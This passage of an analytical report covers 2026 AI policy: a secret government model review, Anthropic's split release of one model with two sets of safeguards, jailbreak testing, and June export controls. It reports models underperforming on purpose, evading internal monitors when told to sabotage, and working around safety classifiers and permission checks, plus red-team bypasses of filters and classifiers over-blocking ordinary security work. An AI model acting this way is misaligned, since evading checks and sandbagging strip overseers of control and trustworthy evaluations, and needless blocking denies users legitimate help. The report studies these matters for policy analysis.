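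Critics on the left and right reply that a company cannot safely refuse. Conner makes this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved its broad launch. Conner concludes that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. In his view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority does.

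The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

The export controls may not legally contradict the order's promise, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. The clause says only that its section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. It does not forbid officials to use their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that relied on the clause would therefore have little protection, which supports Conner's broader point even if "contradiction" is too strong.

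Courts could still stop an outright licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose one without a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order does not invoke such a statute. Courts are poorly placed to check informal pressure, however. Protect Democracy notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without any public order, so there was no formal decision for a court to review.

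The events that Conner relies on took place in June and July, before the framework was finished. They show that the government was willing to intervene and that one company changed its plans at the government's request. They are weaker evidence of how the framework has worked since August. The release of Astra fits either account. A voluntary review might have found nothing that worried officials, or OpenAI might have waited for approval because it did not dare release the model without it. A better test would be how the government responded to a developer that refused a review or released a model against official advice.

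The approval process may fall short of licensing, since someone who applies for a licence normally knows the requirements and can appeal against a refusal. In June Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", in remarks to Politico reported by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed.

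Conner accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that an administration with secret rules could favour its friends. It could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model while approving a rival's. He presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that either has happened. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

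The case for an informal scheme is that it can adapt as models improve, while a law might not keep up. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was elusive. Trump added that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. But officials could revise a published framework as quickly as a secret one, so the need for flexibility does not explain why the White House has kept the document to itself.

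### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. If the NSA tests models on current software, as Irregular does, a successful run may uncover unpatched flaws, and publishing the details would help attackers exploit them. A list of the hardest tasks would also show attackers which techniques the government expects models to master and where it thinks defences are weak. Published tasks can end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench.

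The government may also want to conceal what it learns. A column in Semafor argues that the review's main use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column also criticises the secrecy, noting that nobody approves medicines by secret methods and that hiding the whole process does not inspire confidence. But it suggests that officials probably have no sound method of certifying a model as safe, and so have less to hide than critics fear.

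If the column is right about the purpose, the review may sometimes conflict with protecting the public. The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it can benefit when a flaw stays unrepaired. The order requires protections on how the government uses the models it receives, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework.

Deciding whether to publish the threshold is harder. A developer that knew it exactly could adjust its training or testing so that a model scored just below it. Models can also score badly on purpose when told to, as OpenAI found with Astra. Keeping the threshold secret makes this kind of gaming more difficult. But the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, so a large company that submits several models can gradually work out the threshold, and such companies are likely the best placed to game it.

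Smaller developers know much less. Any developer can in principle ask the government whether its model is covered, but the procedure for asking is part of a framework that uninvited companies have not seen. This hardly matters for most of them, because their models are far from the frontier and Axios reported that the framework would probably leave them out. But a small company with an unusually capable model cannot tell whether to set aside a month for a government review, or whether officials might object after it has announced a launch date.

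Secrecy may also affect sales. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that only a few people had seen the document and that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions. The coalition argues in its letter that this could entrench the largest laboratories, and Stan (2026) emphasised the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Some open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. However, Nolan reported that some observers think developers outside the framework benefit because they face fewer regulatory obstacles as they try to catch up. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has yet produced figures on sales or launch delays.

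Even engineers at a participating company might not be allowed to learn why the NSA designated a model they trained, because most employees of AI laboratories have no security clearance. This would make it hard for them to correct a mistaken result or reduce the ability that caused the designation.

The reasons for hiding the tasks apply much less to the rest of the scheme. OpenAI publishes written descriptions of its High and Critical thresholds, and the AI Security Institute describes its cyber ranges and reports how far models get. The White House could similarly describe the level of ability it worries about while keeping the tasks and scores classified. Publishing a timetable for the review, a way to contest a result and the criteria for choosing partners would hardly help an attacker break into a computer.

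The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a way to check a secret benchmark without publishing it. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, but they would be less independent of the government because they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water utility, for example, could then see whether it qualified without learning anything about the test.

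### Models inside the company

The government's 30 days of access depend on a planned release. A company may train a model, let its staff use it for months and connect it to its own software before setting a release date, or it may decide never to release the model. The order lets developers consult the government about models under development, but it provides for government access only before a model goes to partners. The August guidance favours versions that are nearly ready for launch.

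This gap matters because a model can cause harm without having any customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Filtering customers' requests and checking their identities could not have prevented the attack, since no customer had asked for it. Preventing it depended on how OpenAI confined and monitored its own agents.

Nolan noted that critics had described internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. She saw the limit on employees' access during the review as a sign that the framework might address it. Even if she is right about whose employees it covers, the limit would last at most 30 days and start after most of the internal use had already happened. It could also interrupt safety work, because the people who test and repair a model are employees too. An article carried by the AI Now Institute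 concluded from leaked details that the framework did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety, and quoted a critic worried about harmful capabilities that companies might still be building or testing.

Developers have begun to set their own rules for this period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company isolated Astra more strictly during development, encrypted its saved copies and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. Staff could not use the model until it had passed an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended. These measures address the danger more directly than a review before launch. But OpenAI designed them, decides whether the model has passed and can change them. Astra could also sometimes evade the internal monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage.

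The September accord addresses the problem more directly than the framework does. Its signatories promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, with staff who have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls. How much these measures help will depend on whether managers listen to warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

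California already requires large frontier developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use. A federal rule could go further and start the government's review when a company first gives a model to its staff, or when the model reaches a certain level of hacking ability in a test during training. Officials would then see dangerous models earlier, but they would have to examine many unfinished versions, including some the company would soon abandon. The company would also have to show the government research that it had not yet decided to turn into a product, and under a voluntary scheme it could decline.

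## One model released as two products

Thresholds for compute or hacking ability classify a whole model, but in June Anthropic sold one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to chosen partners. They have the same weights, so any hacking skill in one is also in the other. They differ only in their safeguards, which is why Anthropic gave them different names.

This design makes it hard to call a model dangerous or safe without saying which product one means. The software company Box pointed out in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, while Fable 5 succeeded in none. A regulator who tested the weights would get the higher figure for both. The restriction now applies to certain requests rather than to the whole model. A programmer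 can use Fable 5 for ordinary code, but a weaker model replies if they ask for an exploit. In June, the American government applied its export controls to both products alike.

### How a request reaches the weaker model

Anthropic describes a check in two stages, followed by a handover:

1. A probe, which is a small program that reads the numbers the model calculates internally, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks like hacking.
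2. A classifier, which is a separate language model, examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together decide whether to block.
3. If they block the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 have to set up this handover themselves.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks its own automated systems had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works by itself, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

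When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Many of the early turns may have been harmless, since an exploit writer begins by reading code, as any programmer would.

Anthropic measured Fable 5's score of zero in a mode that blocks requests without passing them on, whereas most customers whose requests are blocked get an answer from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a working Firefox exploit in only 8.8 per cent of trials, so switching to it removes most of the ability to write exploits. The switch removes much less of the ability to reproduce flaws that somebody has already described, which CyberGym tests. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 per cent on that test and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, though they are weaker than Fable 5's.

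### Four categories of request

In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts security work into four categories:

- Prohibited use covers ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, phishing that delivers malware, hiding from antivirus software, and moving stolen data off its owner's machines.
- High-risk dual use covers exploit writing, penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), password attacks, moving from one machine to another inside a network, and searching for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find.
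- Low-risk dual use covers scanning publicly accessible systems, research on encryption protocols, and searching for flaws that other tools or models can already find.
- Benign use covers secure programming, debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to break-ins and studying for security qualifications.

The classifiers should block everything in the two most dangerous categories and allow everything benign. Anthropic expects them to block a large fraction of low-risk requests but still allow many.

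Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise some prohibited activities, such as hiding from antivirus software and extracting data, but it judges that these skills help attackers far more. High-risk activities are part of a security professional's daily work, and the same request may be legitimate or criminal depending on who sends it and whether the system's owner has agreed. Fable 5 cannot reliably establish either, so Anthropic blocks all high-risk activities for the public and relaxes the rules only for customers it has vetted.

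Some boundaries are narrow. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. The rule on searching for flaws is harder still to apply, because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. When a user asks Fable 5 to check a file, the classifier has the request and the code, but nobody yet knows what flaws the code contains or how hard they are to find. A search that is high-risk today also becomes low-risk once a rival model can do it, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

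### The safety margin

A classifier can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic can reduce the misses by blocking more requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it said it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In an invented example, users send 100,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and blocks 2,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99 but blocks 10,000 harmless ones. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 8,000 more harmless ones. It is worth having only if each harmful request could do a great deal of damage, as Anthropic believes is the case for Mythos-class models.

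The margin also makes small jailbreaks less serious. A user who tricks the classifier into allowing slightly more than it should usually gets only material inside the margin, which is probably harmless. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be of this kind.

### Sorting some requests

The table applies the July list to eight requests. The last column shows how each request is treated after 1 September, when Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and changed one rule.

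| Request | Category | Fable 5 in July | Fable 5.1 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to a customer about a late delivery | Not security work | Fable answers | Fable answers |
| Find out why a program crashes | Benign | Fable should answer, but some blocks occur | Fable should answer, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Fix a flaw that somebody has reported | Benign | Fable should answer, but some blocks occur | Fable should answer, with fewer mistaken blocks |
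| Scan one's own source code for common flaws | Low-risk dual use | Fable or Opus 4.8 | Fable should answer |
| Scan one's own source code for flaws that other models miss | High-risk dual use | Opus 4.8 | Fable should answer |
| Write an exploit | High-risk dual use | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Write a phishing message that carries malware | Prohibited | Opus 4.8, which may refuse | Opus 4.8, which may refuse |
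| Write a scam email without malware | Out of scope | The hacking classifiers do not cover it | The hacking classifiers do not cover it |

Debugging is less certain than its category suggests, because after the June suspension Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The scam email is out of scope because these classifiers are designed to detect hacking, and a fraud that relies only on persuasion involves no hacking. Anthropic says it blocks some out-of-scope activities with separate classifiers and does not consider others harmful, but it does not specify in the list which applies to scams. The model may also refuse because of its training.

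A very common kind of email falls between these two. It contains no malware but links to a fake login page. The list puts password theft under high-risk dual use but leaves out "social engineering without malware or other cyber context". A request to build the fake page would probably count as hacking, but the classifier might struggle to tell a request for the message alone from ordinary office correspondence. Security awareness training is benign, but a company's request for a realistic phishing message to train its staff could resemble a prohibited one.

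### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions covers handovers for any reason, including questions about biology and attempts to copy the model. Someone who does typical work and opens 20 sessions a week would therefore see at most about one interruption a week, though security teams' work is not typical, as Box objected.

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be recognising security as a topic instead of separating harmful work from harmless. Anthropic listed incident response as benign in July, so by its own standard these were probably mistakes. Lee's first tests are too little evidence to show how common such mistakes were.

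*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise. It added that nobody had to use Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. That option helped security teams, but they had to either give up the better model's help on ordinary code as well or switch between the two models.

Users objected more strongly to a restriction they could not see. The original safeguards quietly made Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier AI models, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its description of these safeguards, which now also pass the request to an Opus model.

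The safeguards also make the model less useful to people who do no security work. In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that, of the two versions of the updated model, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Because the weights are identical, the safeguards are the most likely cause of the gap, although some of the tasks may have involved security. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5, which scored 52.3 per cent.

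The interruptions also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major complaint among developers.

### How well the safeguards held at launch

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from withholding a Mythos-class model to selling one. Anthropic said it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

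Its best-known evidence was a bug bounty, a competition that paid outsiders for successful jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method for using the model as if it had no safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing, but nearly all of that testing was on a different model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's longer technical account, a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, two of which succeeded on single, fairly simple tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

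Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind and try again, got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones, at least against that attacker.

Skilled testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) did better, needing only a few hours to make Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long one reliably. They were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. Another outside tester had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because AISI developed a new method.

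A simple calculation suggests why long attacks are harder to get past the classifiers. Suppose a jailbreak works 90 per cent of the time at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's simulated corporate one, without a single block is:

0.9³² ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent

An attacker can improve these odds by rephrasing a blocked request or giving the blocked step to another model. A company called Trajectory Labs built a custom harness that got Opus 4.8, under safeguards like Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. The method already worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, and adapting it to the final version took five days.

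Anthropic expected roughly this. It wrote that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would respond quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### Moving the line in September

Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, however hard they are to find. It still does not handle requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled binaries, the machine-readable files in which companies usually distribute programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own software's source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

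This rule is much easier to apply than the July one because a classifier can detect whether a file is source code, but it is a less reliable indicator of intent. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so an attacker can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in it. This includes the operating systems and video tools in which Mythos Preview made its most famous discoveries. But a company that has lost the source code of an old program cannot use Fable 5.1 to check the binary.

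Allowing these searches gave users little extra help, because Opus 5 already offered nearly the same. In a test on open-source programs, Opus 5 triggered at least a crash in 79.4 per cent of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7 per cent. Mythos 5.1 did better at the next stage, gaining full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with only 4 for Opus 5. The new limit therefore falls roughly where the restricted model starts to outperform Opus 5.

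Anthropic estimated that the hacking safeguards would intervene about 60 per cent less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that fall comes from the new rule and part from more accurate classifiers. In biology, where the rules for professional research stayed strict, Anthropic rewrote the principles behind its classifier, used them to produce new training examples and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut handovers by about 85 per cent.

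Anthropic also sells some of Mythos's skill without giving buyers direct access to the model. Since August, its product Claude Security has used Mythos 5, and later Mythos 5.1, to scan business customers' code. The customer chooses the code and receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That seems right for exploits, but a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw is still useful to an attacker, so the arrangement also depends on customers scanning only their own code.

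### The models on sale in November

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, and organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For most everyday coding and office tasks, Anthropic suggests Claude Opus 5.5 rather than either of these, with Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the tiers below Opus.

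Everyday models have meanwhile caught up with the restricted models of a few months ago. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack scenarios, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Opus 5.5 a score of 67.6 per cent without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted in September, scored 61.7 per cent. Mythos 5.2 is ahead again at 76.3 per cent, but Anthropic can no longer rely on its everyday models being poor at hacking. Vetted security teams can apply for fuller access to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as they can for Mythos. Anthropic therefore now sells these two models with more than one level of safeguards as well, though it doesn't give each version its own name.

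Fable 5.2 still passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, although it sends biology questions to the newer Opus 5. This is probably because later Opus models are too good at writing exploits to be a safe substitute. Without safeguards, Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4 per cent of trials, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8. As the models improve, customers with legitimate security questions will therefore notice a larger drop in quality when a classifier reroutes their requests.

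### Other developers

OpenAI has also varied what a single model, GPT-6 Astra, will do for different people. It has a separately named product for approved customers, GPT-6 Cyber, but the name alone is not enough to tell whether this relates to Astra as Mythos does to Fable or is a model with further training in security. In a table of results, Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench but warns that each company's score comes from different tasks, so the figure cannot be used to rank it against Mythos. The table has no hacking score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

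A developer of open-weight models cannot divide a model in this way, because it does not control the downloaded copies.

### If the safeguards fail

The main objection to the design is that Anthropic has given everyone access to a Mythos-class model and relies on filters to block its dangerous capabilities. Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to obtain access, but anyone can use Fable 5 and would need only a good enough jailbreak. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Expert Insights, in *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* (2026), that claims about jailbreak resistance describe a single moment because attackers adapt. She would judge a developer by how quickly it finds and closes new gaps.

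While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model itself sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored.

Anthropic replies that the classifiers are only one layer of its defenses. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and keeps records of conversations for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. An attacker has to get past the classifiers repeatedly without being noticed, and a method that took days to develop may stop working once Anthropic discovers it. Because Fable is a closed model, a fix applies to all users at once.

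This reply works best for criminals who want to attack many targets, because they have to use a jailbreak often enough for Anthropic to notice. It is weaker for a well-funded group that wants one exploit for one widely used program. Such a group could spend weeks on a jailbreak, use it once, and still have the exploit after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The record-keeping is also incomplete for now, because some eligible business customers are allowed to use Fable 5.2 without any data retention until Anthropic finishes a monitoring system that stores the records on the customers' own servers.

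Withholding the model from the public would protect better against that group, but it would deny everyone the model's help with ordinary work, which makes up the great majority of sessions. Releasing the model as two products is easier to defend when the filters are ready before the model is. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for this purpose.

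## The June 2026 export controls and the grading of safeguard failures

Selling one model as two products works only while the safeguards on the public version hold. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted both products in response to a report that these safeguards had failed. The parties still disagree about how serious the failure was.

### Eighteen days in June

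Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called between then and Friday morning.

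Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

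Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while the public still had access to neither model.

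The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* links the return to a new system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's account mentions no such system.

### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent Nvidia such letters about selling its products to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.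 The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* drew on Bloomberg's report.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

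Nationality became the criterion because officials chose to use export controls, which govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Nationality is a poor criterion for keeping a jailbreak from criminals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also points out that a bar on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

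The criterion is also hard to apply to an online service. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who typed them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the two models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that passes on their requests.

### Whether using a model is an export

The directive assumed that anyone who receives an answer from a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January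 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers that, under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Another argument treats the model's answers, rather than the model, as the controlled technology, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to make or use a controlled item. This argument would avoid the difficulty about access, but the letter named the two models and not any kind of answer.

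Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face and thought the weights were the clearest case of controlled technology. But the weights stay on servers when customers use a model online, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. The weakness of the second legal ground is that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country, whatever they wanted the model for.

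Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had ruled.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control specifying which technical abilities concern it. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence, as chip exporters generally do. The government would first have to decide on a threshold, which it was still working on in June under the executive order signed ten days before the directive.

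### What Amazon's researchers found

According to an account Anthropic published on 30 June, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, mentioned only that the model had identified a few minor, already known flaws. The later detail makes the finding somewhat more serious, since exploit writing is one of the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

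Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. This leaves open whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had financial reasons not to raise a false alarm, though it also sells AI models to some of Anthropic's customers.

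David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a cyber weapon and called the controls a reluctant step. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official attributed the controls to the company's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

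Semafor reported a more serious suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in conversations with the company.

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the report it believed had prompted the directive showed abilities that other public models also had. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer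 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

These accounts are partly compatible, since the jailbreak may have been minor and Anthropic may still have dismissed it faster than officials thought proper. It is harder to judge whether officials would have treated another company the same way. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic was contesting the label in court. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the selective use of export controls against a firm out of favour. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

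### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to a Mythos-class model.

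The comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the report were harmless by the standards of June 2026, but weaker evidence that the technique was. Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had shown that the safeguards could fail, and the same method, used on harder code, might have produced something that Haiku could not match. Anthropic said it would not, but its announcement did not include the prompts or success rates behind the comparison.

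It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says that the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and a hundred blocked attempts would also give its monitoring many chances to detect the attacker. Repairing the bypass increased false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The false alarms affected programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute, even though the bypass was not dangerous by Anthropic's own account.

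Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led it to impose the controls, and the new classifier can explain only part of the decision to lift them.

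Anthropic's promises probably explain much of the rest. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so and no appeal procedure. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

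### When a failure should restrict a model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a user who gets past Fable 5's safeguards is using something closer to Mythos 5 for that request. One could argue that any successful jailbreak turns the public model into the restricted one. Anthropic objected that this standard would halt every new release in the industry, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle how large a failure would justify a recall.

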